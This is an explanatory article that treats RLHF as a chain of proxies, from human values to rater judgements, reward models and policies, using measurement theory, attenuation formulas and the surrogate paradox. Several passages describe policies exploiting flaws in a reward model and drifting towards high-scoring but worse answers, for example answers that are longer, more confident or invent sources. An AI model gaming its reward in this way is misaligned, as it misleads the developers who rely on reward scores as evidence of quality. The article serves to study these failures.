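# Measurement error in preference learning, from human values to rater judgements, reward model and policy

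## The preference-learning pipeline and the terms of measurement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers use it mainly where no answer key exists. A program can check a sum or run code, but it can't settle which of two explanations is clearer or which reply to a worried patient is kinder. So developers pay people to compare answers, train a second model to predict the comparisons, and train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly.

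Each step relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one nobody can observe directly. Developers care about whether answers are good, but they work from a record of raters' clicks. They fit a reward model to those clicks, then train a language model to score highly on the reward model. Psychologists and survey researchers have studied for more than a century how far a recorded score can differ from what it is meant to measure, and most of their vocabulary applies here.

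### One prompt through the pipeline

Before RLHF begins, a language model learns to predict text from a very large corpus and is usually trained on example answers written by people. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, illustrate the next step with a real case from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on chatbots. A rater compared two responses to a prompt asking who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and recommended checking a current source. The rater preferred GPT-4's response.

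Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. How much of the rater's opinion is recorded depends on the rating form, and Lambert shows several in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF. Anthropic's early Claude data used an eight-point scale with no tie, so the rater had to lean one way, while the public comparison site Chatbot Arena allowed ties. Almost everyone then reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which removes the difference between a rater who found the second response barely better and one who found it far better. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that public datasets often include timestamps and less reliably include rater identities, but usually omit how long the rater had been working and what they had just been reading.

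The next step turns many such choices into a scoring rule. A reward model is typically a language model whose last layer developers have swapped for one that outputs a single number, r, for any prompt and response. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, ties those numbers to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

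If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance, a two-point lead 88%, and a three-point lead 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula, which amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both leaves the probabilities unchanged. The scores have no natural zero, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

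Last comes the policy, which is the language model itself, seen as a distribution over responses to a prompt. Training raises its average reward but charges for drift:

maximise: average r − τ × KL(policy, starting policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those it started with, and τ sets how heavily the objective penalises that movement. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, a policy can exploit the weaknesses of an imperfect reward model instead of improving. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, adds that the policy may come to write responses unlike any the reward model was trained on. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact solution to the objective, in which each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/τ).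 Any error in r is therefore also divided by τ and exponentiated. If one response scores two points above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 7 when τ is 1, and about 55 when τ is 0.5.

Some newer methods train the policy directly on the chosen and rejected responses, but separate reward models are still in use. The open training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) includes a stage that uses an off-the-shelf reward model, trained on data that other people had gathered. *Rufus-Air* describes the scores from such models as "unbounded and noisy", meaning that a higher score does not always indicate a better response.

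### Five quantities, two of them out of sight

| Quantity | What it is | In the example | Can anyone observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value (V) | How good a response is by the standard the training should serve | How good each answer about the president really is | No |
| Judgement (J) | The stable assessment a rater or group would reach on average over repeated ratings | Where opinion would settle if raters met the pair afresh many times | Only by estimate, from repeated ratings |
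| Rating (L) | One recorded score or choice, random error included | "Second response preferred" | Yes |
| Reward model (R) | A model trained on ratings that gives a response a numerical score | A number for each answer | Yes, for any response |
| Policy | The language model in training | How often it now names Ramaphosa | Yes, by sampling |

Each step from one row to the next is a link. The quantity in the top row, V, is the one that matters, but it is not well defined until someone specifies whose standard counts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) discusses OpenAI's 2022 instructions to its raters, which asked them to ensure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. A rater could reasonably read that as a request to apply company policy, their own sense of those words, or the community's. Each reading gives a different V, so the same choice by a rater may be accurate under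 one and wrong under another.

The usual check on a reward model, which appears lower in the table, compares R with L. Developers measure accuracy by counting how often R picks the response that a rater picked. Lambert calls this accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

### Two bathroom scales

Suppose a man who weighs exactly 70 kilos steps on two scales, five times each. The first reads 72 every time. The second reads 68, 71, 70, 73 and 68. The first scale has a systematic error, which recurs in the same direction, so averaging any number of readings still gives 72. The second has random error, which averages to zero over repeated, independent readings, and these five happen to average exactly 70.

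Variance measures the spread as the average squared distance of the readings from their average. The second scale's readings lie 2, 1, 0, 3 and 2 kilos from the average of 70, so their variance is (4 + 1 + 0 + 9 + 4) / 5 = 3.6, while the variance of the first scale's readings is zero.

Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology, starts from one line:

observed score = true score + error

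The theory assumes that errors average to zero and are uncorrelated with the true scores. The variance of the observed scores is then the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors, and reliability is the true-score variance divided by the observed variance. For a crowd of adults whose true weights have a variance of 100, the second scale's reliability is 100 / 103.6, or about 0.97. For a team of jockeys whose true weights have a variance of only 4, it drops to 4 / 7.6, or about 0.53, even though the scale's error variance is still 3.6. The reliability of ratings also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. A rater who easily tells a good answer from gibberish may be close to guessing between two polished answers from the same model.

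Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, and runs from −1 to 1. Suppose people are weighed on two scales. The correlation between the readings is 1 if people who weigh more on one scale always weigh proportionally more on the other, and 0 if one reading doesn't help predict the other. Correlation can be used to estimate reliability without knowing anyone's true weight, by weighing everyone twice and correlating the two sets of readings. Under the classical assumptions, that correlation equals the reliability. Random error in either of two measures also lowers the correlation between them, an effect called attenuation.

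Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the quantity it should measure. A measurement can be perfectly reliable and still wrong, because repeating it does not reveal an error that is the same every time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees high, and warns that reliability analysis does not detect systematic bias.

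Preference learning uses only differences between responses, so an error that is the same for every response does no harm, just as a scale that adds two kilos to everybody still ranks everybody correctly. A scale that reads heavier for taller people would be harmful, and raters can err in a similar way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists among the common faults of preference data that longer answers look more helpful and that fluent but wrong answers win comparisons.

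The word "true" is also misleading. In the classical theory, a true score is the average reading an instrument would give over endless repetitions, so the man's true score on the first scale is 72. For ratings, the true score is J, and V does not appear in the equation. L differs from J by random error, but any difference between J and V recurs with each new rating.

The Bradley–Terry model makes the same assumption. Zeng and colleagues derive it by supposing that the rater perceives each response's reward plus a random error and picks the response with the larger sum. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, this gives the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The model therefore accounts for random error but not systematic error. If raters are biased towards long answers, fitting the model adds that bias to the reward r, where it can't be distinguished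 from quality.

### The rater as part of the instrument

A psychological test measures a person, and the questions are the instrument. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a survey respondent who watches three hours of television a day but reports two hours on one occasion and four on another. The true score of three belongs to the respondent. Chew and colleagues point out that when people label data for machine learning, the true score belongs to the item being labelled, and the rater becomes part of the measuring device. In RLHF the item is the response or, strictly, the difference between two responses.

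A personality test is meant to measure differences between people, but in preference learning the simplest view treats differences between raters judging the same pair of answers as errors in the measuring instrument. That view is hard to defend when raters hold different but equally defensible standards.

Chew and colleagues divide labelling error into parts due to the difficulty of the item, the rater's lasting habits, and temporary states such as tiredness or distraction. They tested this division on 500 items from a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. Departures from the consensus label varied most from item to item, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale, against 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between rounds of labelling. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a departure, but this partly results from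 how Chew and colleagues identified those items, which was from the annotations themselves. Judging sentences is also a different task from choosing between chatbot answers, though the errors in this dataset were clearly of more than one kind.

Whether an error is random or systematic also depends on what one averages over. If a rater dislikes bullet points, averaging repeated ratings from that rater will not remove the effect of the dislike. Averaging over a hundred raters with unrelated dislikes removes most of the effect, but not if all hundred share the same dislike. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply this reasoning to working conditions. If stressful shifts push many raters in the same direction for months, averaging their ratings will not remove the resulting error. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and have not shown that it happens, but the arithmetic behind it is sound.

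### From psychometrics to data labelling

Charles Spearman worked out in 1904 how to correct a correlation for measurement error, and Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick set out the classical theory in full in 1968. Survey researchers used the same model to study how answers depart from the facts. The choice models behind Bradley–Terry have similar origins. According to Zeng and colleagues, their first uses included describing how people tell perceptual stimuli apart.

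For years, machine learning researchers mostly treated wrong labels as noise to filter out or train around. In 2021, Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach argued that many failures of fairness in algorithms come from a mismatch between a concept, such as risk, and the proxy used to measure it. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, extend the argument to labelling itself. They reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects, and found that teams rely mainly on agreement between annotators to judge quality. Agreement is some evidence of reliability but poor evidence of validity, because annotators can all misread the concept in the same way. Agreement between annotators also doesn't show whether each annotator labels consistently, and researchers rarely report checking this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than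 80,000 papers on language processing, of which 56 reported asking the same annotator to label the same item twice.

### Whether the errors compound

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe RLHF as relying on an implicit measurement model with three assumptions: people have preferences about the responses, the rating task captures those preferences, and aggregation recovers the true signal when raters disagree. They doubt the first two for value-laden questions in particular. If any of the three assumptions fails, it introduces an error into the pipeline. How later stages change that error is a separate question.

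The errors might multiply, with each link keeping only a fraction of what the previous one passed on. They might also cancel. If the rater in the PRISM example had chosen the Jacob Zuma answer by accident, thousands of other comparisons would have outweighed the mistake, and the fitted reward model could end up closer to J than a typical single rating is. Or the errors might pass through unchanged. GPT-4's answer was more accurate, longer and more cautious, and the label doesn't show which of these decided the choice. If raters often reward length for its own sake, more ratings of this sort will only make the reward model learn that preference more precisely.

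Not every error in R does damage. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial by their effect on the true reward as the policy trains. An error can be beneficial because training can stall when the policy puts too much probability on responses of middling quality. A reward model that wrongly gives such a response a low score may help the policy get past it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, similarly holds that the target can improve, stagnate or decline as a proxy score rises, and that which of these occurs needs to be measured. The result may well differ between links in the pipeline, since fitting a reward model averages over many ratings, whereas training a policy pushes it towards whatever scores highest.

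## What measurement theory predicts when one proxy is built on another

Errors in a chain of proxies can multiply, cancel or pass through unchanged, depending mainly on how the error at one link relates to the error at the next. Much of the algebra for this comes from Spearman's 1904 paper. According to a commentary at the Personality Project, Spearman used the paper to explain Francis Galton and Karl Pearson's correlation coefficient to psychologists in simple terms.

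### How noise weakens a correlation

Suppose two instruments score the same set of responses, giving observed scores X and Y:

X = T + E

Y = U + F

T and U are the true scores, and E and F are the errors. T and U can be different quantities. For example, T might be a rater's stable opinion of an answer, and U the number of mistakes in it. Spearman's formula assumes that the errors are uncorrelated with each other and with both true scores.

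Covariance is the average product of two quantities' distances from their own averages. Dividing it by both standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) gives the correlation. Multiplying out (T + E) × (U + F) produces four covariances. Three of them involve an error, so they are zero, and the covariance of X and Y equals that of T and U. Noise therefore leaves the top of the fraction alone, but it enlarges the bottom, because errors widen the spread of the observed scores. The reliability of X, written rel X, is the variance of T divided by the variance of X, so the standard deviation of T is √(rel X) times that of X. The same goes for Y, and substituting both gives the attenuation formula:

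corr(X, Y) = corr(T, U) × √(rel X × rel Y)

If the true scores correlate at 0.90 and the reliabilities are 0.66 and 0.80, the observed correlation is only 0.65. Scoring more responses makes the estimate of 0.65 more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 0.90, as the textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out. Scoring each response several times and averaging the scores does bring it closer, because averaging raises the reliability.

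Dividing the observed correlation by √(rel X × rel Y) recovers the true one. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* relays several cautions, including that this correction doesn't make the instruments better predictors and is no substitute for precise measurement. It can show whether a low correlation comes from noisy measurement or from two quantities that are unrelated. The corrected value can exceed 1, which is impossible for a real correlation, and Schumacker recommends reporting such values as 1.0. In preference learning they deserve a closer look. They may come from a small sample or too low an estimate of reliability, but they can also arise because the reward model has learned the habits of the raters who are testing it. Its errors are then correlated with theirs, while the formula assumes that the errors are uncorrelated.

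A special case of the formula gives the correlation between a score X and its own true score T. T has no error, so its reliability is 1, and the formula reduces to corr(T, X) = √(rel X). *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) uses this result to calculate how well a perfect essay-scoring program could do when the only available marks come from raters who make errors. It defines an essay's true score as the average mark a whole population of raters would give it, which corresponds to J. Even a program that output every true score exactly would correlate with the recorded marks X at only √(rel X).

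Two human markers agree less well than that because both are noisy. On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners, agreement between two markers averaged 0.50 across six traits, where 1 is perfect. The estimated ceiling for agreement with the average of both markers was 0.82. A published scoring model reached 0.69, though on a different split of the data. A model can therefore agree with human marks better than another human does simply because its scores are less noisy, without any insight that people lack. Uto also warns that the real ceiling may be lower than the estimate if raters share a bias.

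### How much of a high score to believe

The attenuation formula describes how closely two scores move together. A developer choosing the highest-scoring response also needs to know how good that response is likely to be. The best-fitting straight line for predicting T from X has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of X. Since E is uncorrelated with T, that covariance is just the variance of T, and the slope is the variance of T over the variance of X, which is the reliability. If T and E are also independent and normally distributed, the line gives the exact average of T at every value of X:

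average T at a given X = mean + rel X × (X − mean)

Suppose ratings average 5 and have a reliability of 0.66. Responses rated 8 then have an average true score of 5 + 0.66 × 3, or about 7, and responses rated 2 have an average true score of about 3. These averages are closer to 5 than the ratings are because extreme ratings tend to include errors that pushed them away from 5. But responses with a true score of 8 receive an average rating of 8, with no shift toward 5.

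*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) applies the same line to reward models. It treats the proxy reward as the sum of a gold reward, which represents the true standard, and independent normal noise. If the gold reward accounts for 66% of the variance in the proxy reward, a policy that gains three points of proxy reward should gain about two points of gold reward. This noise makes progress look greater than it is, but a higher proxy reward still predicts a higher gold reward because the line's slope is always positive.

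The prediction depends on both assumptions. If a few errors are far larger than any true difference between responses, the highest scores are mostly error, and the average true score among them can fall back towards the mean. The slope also changes if the reward model has already allowed for noise. A model that predicts the average J for each response as well as its information permits has already shrunk its scores, so J rises by one point, on average, for each point of R. Some results in Wen and colleagues' own optimisation runs fell well off the predicted curve, which suggests that their reward models also had other kinds of error.

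### From agreement rates to reliability

RLHF datasets mostly record choices, so they often contain no numerical ratings to correlate. Researchers usually report the agreement rate, the share of comparisons in which two raters prefer the same response. A formula that William Sheppard published in 1899 converts this rate into a correlation. *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) notes that Stieltjes had proposed the result earlier.

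Let D₁ be how much better the first rater finds response A than response B, and let D₂ be the same for the second rater. Each rater chooses A if their D is positive, so the raters agree when D₁ and D₂ have the same sign. Suppose D₁ and D₂ are jointly normal with correlation r. Randomly labelling the responses A and B makes both means zero.

*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) gives a short geometric proof. Draw two arrows of length 1 from the same point, with an angle between them whose cosine is r. Now pick a random point from a round, two-dimensional normal cloud centred where the arrows start. The distances of the random point along the two arrows behave exactly like D₁ and D₂. They have opposite signs only if a line through the centre, at right angles to the direction of the random point, passes between the arrows. Every orientation of that line is equally likely, so the chance is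 the angle between the arrows divided by π, or arccos(r)/π. The agreement rate A is therefore

A = 1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

*Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (2026) states that the chance that both quantities are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π). Doubling this to include the cases where both are negative gives A.

If the two raters respond to the same true difference in J, with independent errors of equal variance, r is the reliability of a single rater. Solving the formula for r gives r = sin(π × (A − 1/2)). Agreement of 63% implies a reliability of about 0.40, and agreement of 73% implies about 0.66.

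The same reasoning gives the highest accuracy a reward model can reach when it is scored against a single rater's choices. A perfect predictor of J has a correlation of √r with that rater's impressions, so it matches a fraction 1/2 + arcsin(√r)/π of the rater's choices.

| Two raters agree | Reliability of one rater (r) | A perfect predictor of J matches one rater |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.16 | 63% |
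| 63% | 0.40 | 72% |
| 73% | 0.66 | 80% |
| 80% | 0.81 | 86% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 93% |

A reward model with 72% accuracy might thus be mediocre or nearly perfect, depending on whose labels it is scored against. Wen and colleagues expressed the accuracy of a noisy reward model against its gold standard as an integral. They found it too complex to solve exactly, so they evaluated it numerically. Sheppard's formula gives the exact solution, which is again 1/2 + arcsin(√rel)/π, where rel is now the reliability of the reward model. Under Wen and colleagues' assumptions, a reward model that agrees with the gold standard on 75% of pairs has a reliability of 0.5, so half of any gain in proxy reward is not a gain in gold-standard reward.

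For 63% agreement, the correlation between the impressions behind the raters' choices is 0.40. Doubling the agreement rate and subtracting 1, a simpler correction for chance, gives 0.26, which is the correlation between the recorded choices, coded as +1 and −1. This correlation is lower because a recorded choice omits how strongly the rater felt, so it is a noisier measurement than the impression. *Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation* (2023) relates the two through Greiner's identity, in which the correlation between choices equals (2/π) × arcsin of the correlation between impressions.

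Real impressions need not follow a normal curve. *Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation* quotes a footnote in which Sheppard said that the formula holds whenever the joint distribution is a "solid of revolution", meaning that, once rescaled, it looks the same from every side. Distributions with more extreme values than the normal can meet this condition, but a mixture of very easy and very hard comparisons may not. Suppose all raters agree on 26% of pairs and toss a coin on the rest. Two raters then agree on 63% of pairs, which is the 26% plus half of the remaining 74%. A perfect predictor also matches a rater only 63% of the time, because it can't predict the coin tosses. At the other extreme, suppose that 75.5% of raters prefer the same response on every pair. Two raters again agree 63% of the time, but a perfect predictor now matches a rater 75.5% of the time.

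These two cases are the limits for any population of raters who judge independently. Whatever the shape of the distribution, the ceiling lies between A and 1/2 + √((A − 1/2)/2), which is 63% to 75.5% for 63% agreement and 73% to 84% for 73% agreement. The normal model's 72% and 80% are reasonable middle estimates, but a gap of a few points between a reward model and its estimated ceiling may be weak evidence about the reward model.

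### Multiplying along the chain

Reliability covers the step between J and a rating. To follow an error from V to R, rescale V, J and R so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Write ρ₁ for corr(V, J) and ρ₂ for corr(J, R). The best straight-line prediction of V from J is then ρ₁J, and the best prediction of R from J is ρ₂J. Adding back whatever each prediction misses gives

V = ρ₁J + √(1 − ρ₁²) × S

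R = ρ₂J + √(1 − ρ₂²) × W

S is the leftover part of value that the raters' judgement doesn't track, such as a factual error that nobody spots. W is the leftover part of the reward that doesn't come from the raters' judgement, such as a quirk of the reward model. Both have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated with J. Multiplying the two lines together and averaging gives

corr(V, R) = ρ₁ρ₂ + √((1 − ρ₁²)(1 − ρ₂²)) × corr(S, W)

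The essay *when is correlation transitive* sets out this derivation for any three variables. If S and W are uncorrelated, the second term vanishes and the product rule remains:

corr(V, R) = corr(V, J) × corr(J, R)

The rule holds when the reward model's errors in reproducing the raters' judgement are unrelated to the errors in that judgement. Each imperfect link then lowers the correlation, so two links of 0.3 leave a correlation of 0.09, and five links of 0.9 leave 0.59. If the reward model reproduces the raters' judgement, J, perfectly, ρ₂ is 1 and the raters' error passes through unchanged.

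Applying the rule to real data takes some care. Suppose that raters' judgement correlates with value at 0.80, that a single rater has a reliability of 0.66, and that a reward model correlates at 0.70 with single ratings it has not seen before. (The ratings here are numerical impressions, before anyone reduces them to a choice. By Sheppard's formula, a correlation of 0.70 means the model picks the rater's preferred response about 75% of the time.)

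The test ratings are noisy, so 0.70 understates how well the reward model tracks J. Correcting for the rater's unreliability means dividing by √0.66, which is 0.81:

corr(J, R) = 0.70 / 0.81 = 0.86

corr(V, R) = 0.80 × 0.86 = 0.69

Treating the rating as one more link in the chain and multiplying all the correlations would be a mistake, because it counts the rater's noise twice. The correlation between J and a single rating is √0.66 = 0.81, so the product would be 0.80 × 0.81 × 0.70 = 0.45. The 0.81 includes the rater's noise, but noise in the test ratings had already lowered the 0.70.

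The product rule requires the middle quantity to account for everything the outer two have in common. A single rating does not do this for J and R, even though ratings come between them in the pipeline. A reward model is trained on thousands of ratings, and much of their random error averages out. Someone who already knew one rater's score for a response could therefore still learn more about J from R. Noise in the training ratings may have made the reward model worse, but corr(J, R) already reflects that.

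If the scores are normal, a reward model with a correlation of 0.69 picks the truly better response about 74% of the time, compared with 65% at a correlation of 0.45. A single rater in this example correlates with value at 0.80 × 0.81 = 0.65 and picks the better response about 73% of the time. The reward model is therefore slightly better than the individual raters whose judgements trained it, even though it has inherited all of their shared misjudgements.

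We can estimate the 0.70 from test ratings and the 0.66 from repeated ratings, but the 0.80 is an assumption because nobody can observe V. If the true value were 0.50 instead of 0.80, corr(V, R) would be 0.43, and the ratings would look the same.

### When the errors at two links are related

Nothing guarantees that S and W are uncorrelated. Their correlation can take any value from −1 to 1, so corr(V, R) can lie anywhere in the range

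ρ₁ρ₂ ± √((1 − ρ₁²)(1 − ρ₂²))

For two links of 0.70, the correlation between the reward model and value can lie anywhere in the range 0.49 ± 0.51, or from about −0.02 to 1. Two fairly strong links are therefore compatible with a reward model that is unrelated to value and with one that correlates perfectly with it. In the worked example, where the links are 0.80 and 0.86, the range is narrower but still runs from 0.38 to 0.99.

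Cook (2019), in *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive*, treats each variable as a direction and each correlation as the cosine of the angle between two directions. A correlation of 0.70 is an angle of about 45.6 degrees, so going from V to J means turning that far, and going from J to R means turning that far again. At one extreme, the second turn continues the first, and V and R end up about 91 degrees apart, with a correlation just below zero. At the other, the second turn reverses the first, so V and R coincide and their correlation is 1. The product rule holds when the second turn is at right angles to the first.

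V and R are certain to be positively correlated only if the two turns add up to less than 90 degrees, or equivalently, if ρ₁² + ρ₂² exceeds 1. R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* states this condition for any three variables. If the two correlations are equal, each must exceed about 0.71.

A made-up case shows how the errors might come to be related. Suppose value depends only on accuracy, while raters give equal weight to accuracy and to a confident tone. Suppose also that accuracy and tone vary equally and independently across responses. The correlation between V and J is then 0.71. Now compare three reward models, each of which correlates with J at 0.95:

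| Reward model | What it rewards | corr(J, R) | corr(V, R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates the raters' bias | Accuracy + 2 × tone | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Copies the bias, with unrelated noise | Accuracy + tone + noise | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Partly corrects the bias | 2 × accuracy + tone | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The product rule gives 0.67, which is correct only for the second model. A bias that the reward model only copies does not break the rule, because corr(V, J) already includes the loss. The rule fails if the reward model adds to the bias or removes some of it. More ratings from the same raters would not distinguish the three models, since all three match J equally well.

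*when is correlation transitive* partly defends the product rule. If the three directions are drawn at random, subject only to the two known correlations, the third correlation is on average exactly ρ₁ρ₂, so the product is a sensible guess for someone who knows nothing else about the variables. In a discussion below the essay, its author agrees that a causal model of what drives the correlations can do better. For reward models, we usually know something about these causes. A reward model that starts from a capable language model may recognise factual errors that raters miss, which would push the correlation above the product. But if a superficial feature is easier to learn than accuracy, the reward model may rely on it even more than the raters do, which would push the correlation below the product.

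Correlation also doesn't measure whether two sets of scores use the same scale. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, imagine a worker who rates five summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and an AI judge that rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is perfect, but if 7 or more is acceptable, the worker accepts three summaries and the judge accepts none. They also compared 33 configurations of AI judges with real workers' ratings. Every configuration ranked pairs of responses better than chance, yet their estimates of the share of acceptable work ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, against the workers' 61.1%. Random noise in the workers' ratings can't explain the differences in average score, because independent errors with a mean of zero lower correlations without changing the expected average.

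The scale of the rewards also matters in policy training. Doubling every score has the same effect on the trained policy as halving τ, the penalty for drift, but leaves corr(J, R) unchanged. Two reward models with identical correlations can therefore cause a policy to drift by very different amounts.

### When raising the proxy lowers the outcome

The correlations so far describe a fixed set of responses. Training changes which responses the policy produces, so it resembles a medical treatment more than a survey. Medical statisticians have long worried about this difference because trials often replace the outcome that matters, such as death from cancer, with a surrogate endpoint that is quicker or easier to measure, such as tumour growth.

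*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, which are disturbances of the heart's rhythm. Patients with more arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart disease, and the drug won approval because it reduced arrhythmias. Follow-up trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate (here, arrhythmias) and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

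Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list three ways it can happen, and each has a plausible counterpart in preference learning. One is a direct effect of the treatment that bypasses the surrogate. Suppose training raises the average reward by 2 points, and each point normally brings half a point of value. If the same training also makes the model invent sources more often, and this lowers value by 1.5 points, value falls by half a point overall. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes the cancer version, in which a toxic drug shrinks tumours but also kills some patients directly. Tumour size can still predict who survives, even though shrinking tumours with this drug doesn't lengthen lives.

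Another is confounding, in which the surrogate and the outcome are correlated because something else causes both. If stronger models write answers that are both longer and more accurate, length will predict accuracy across responses from different models. But training one model to write longer answers won't necessarily make them more accurate.

The last possibility is that the treatment improves the surrogate for some people and affects the outcome for others. The same can happen with prompts in place of patients. Suppose training raises reward by one point on 90 casual prompts without changing value, and lowers both reward and value by one point on 10 medical prompts. Average reward rises by 0.8, while average value falls by 0.1.

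Even a simple case can produce the paradox. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers a prompt with three possible answers, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting policy gives the first two answers 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The reward is a weighted sum of true quality (60%) and a spurious score (40%), and the third answer's spurious score is high enough to give it the highest reward. Under the starting policy, reward and quality are positively correlated, because nearly all the responses are the first two answers and the reward ranks those correctly. But as τ falls towards zero, the trained policy gives the third answer almost every time, and average quality drops from 0.74 to 0.40.

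This can't happen under the straight-line model that Wen and colleagues used, where a higher reward always means a higher average gold reward. The rare answer barely affects a correlation computed under the starting policy, but it determines the result under the trained one. A high correlation on ordinary responses is therefore weak evidence about responses that the policy rarely produced before training.

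*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* reproduces three questions for judging a surrogate, proposed by Tyler VanderWeele, a statistician who studied the conditions for avoiding the paradox. The first is whether the treatment might harm the outcome directly. The second is whether confounding might explain the association between surrogate and outcome. The third is whether the treatment might change the surrogate in some people while the surrogate affects the outcome in others. Answering these questions takes knowledge of the treatment as well as statistics.

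According to Shafie Khorassani and colleagues, VanderWeele thought the most effective safeguard was to compare many trials and see whether treatments that improved the surrogate also improved the outcome. A strong correlation between the two effects isn't enough, though. If the effects are small, the treatment in a new trial can easily improve one and worsen the other, whereas large benefits on both make a reversal unlikely even when the correlation is low. In preference learning, a trial corresponds to a whole training run, so the relevant correlation is between the change in average reward and the change in average value across many runs. Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons doesn't measure this correlation.

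## From values to judgements: whether raters judge the right thing

The worked example in the previous section had to assume a correlation of 0.80 between raters' judgements and value. Testing that assumption requires evidence about what people respond to when they compare two answers.

A judgement can leave out something that matters, which psychologists call construct underrepresentation. For example, a rater without medical training may not notice that an answer fails to mention a dangerous drug interaction. Raters can also be influenced by things that don't matter, such as length, a confident tone or flattery. The resulting variation in their judgements is called construct-irrelevant variance.

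The correlation between V and J doesn't distinguish these failures. Suppose value is the sum of accuracy and safety, which vary independently and by the same amount. If raters notice only accuracy, the correlation is 0.71, the same as in the previous section's example of raters who rewarded an irrelevant confident tone. But training on judgements from raters who overlook safety would let safety drift, whereas training on judgements from raters who reward tone would push the policy towards the tone they like.

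### What clinicians and lawyers reward

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) checked whether medical experts prefer the safer of two answers. Over 700 clinicians made 26,804 comparisons without knowing which model had written which answer. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. In the roughly 5,200 comparisons with the necessary scores, the chosen answer scored lower than the rejected one on harmlessness 4.0% of the time and on accuracy 2.1% of the time. It scored the same or lower on harmlessness 46.0% of the time and on accuracy 39.0% of the time.

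Elhassan and colleagues conclude that a large share of the choices carry no positive safety signal, but most of these are ties, where a clinician who finds both answers equally safe has to choose on other grounds. Cases where the clinician chose the answer they scored as less safe are better evidence of invalid judgement, and they are rare. Their number may be somewhat understated, because the same clinician made the choice and gave the scores, and a good overall impression of an answer can raise its score on every criterion.

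Differences in accuracy and harmlessness predicted the clinicians' choices about as well as differences in length, clarity and completeness did. On a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, the two sets reached 0.55 and 0.59 separately, and 0.73 when combined with two minor behavioural features. The two sets overlap heavily, as clear and complete answers also tended to get good safety scores. Elhassan and colleagues class completeness as a surface feature, which is debatable in medicine, where leaving out a warning sign can be the most dangerous mistake in an answer.

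Length is more worrying because winning answers were systematically longer, yet clinicians gave longer answers a failing accuracy score about 50% of the time, compared with 24% for shorter ones. Difficult cases may have drawn longer answers, so these figures don't show that length misled the raters.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate length from quality in legal work. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents at three intended levels of quality and asked 51 practising lawyers to assess them. In pairwise comparisons, the lawyers picked the document meant to be better 66.9% of the time. Those documents were usually also longer, so to vary length independently of quality, the researchers regenerated the weaker document in some pairs to reverse which was longer. Returning lawyers judged 300 of these comparisons.

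About 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length, assuming that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it. If that share held across the whole dataset, length would account for about 11 of the 17 percentage points above chance. Yang and colleagues caution that this need not be bias, since careful legal work has to cover edge cases, which takes space. Regenerating a document at a different length can also change its substance, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of length.

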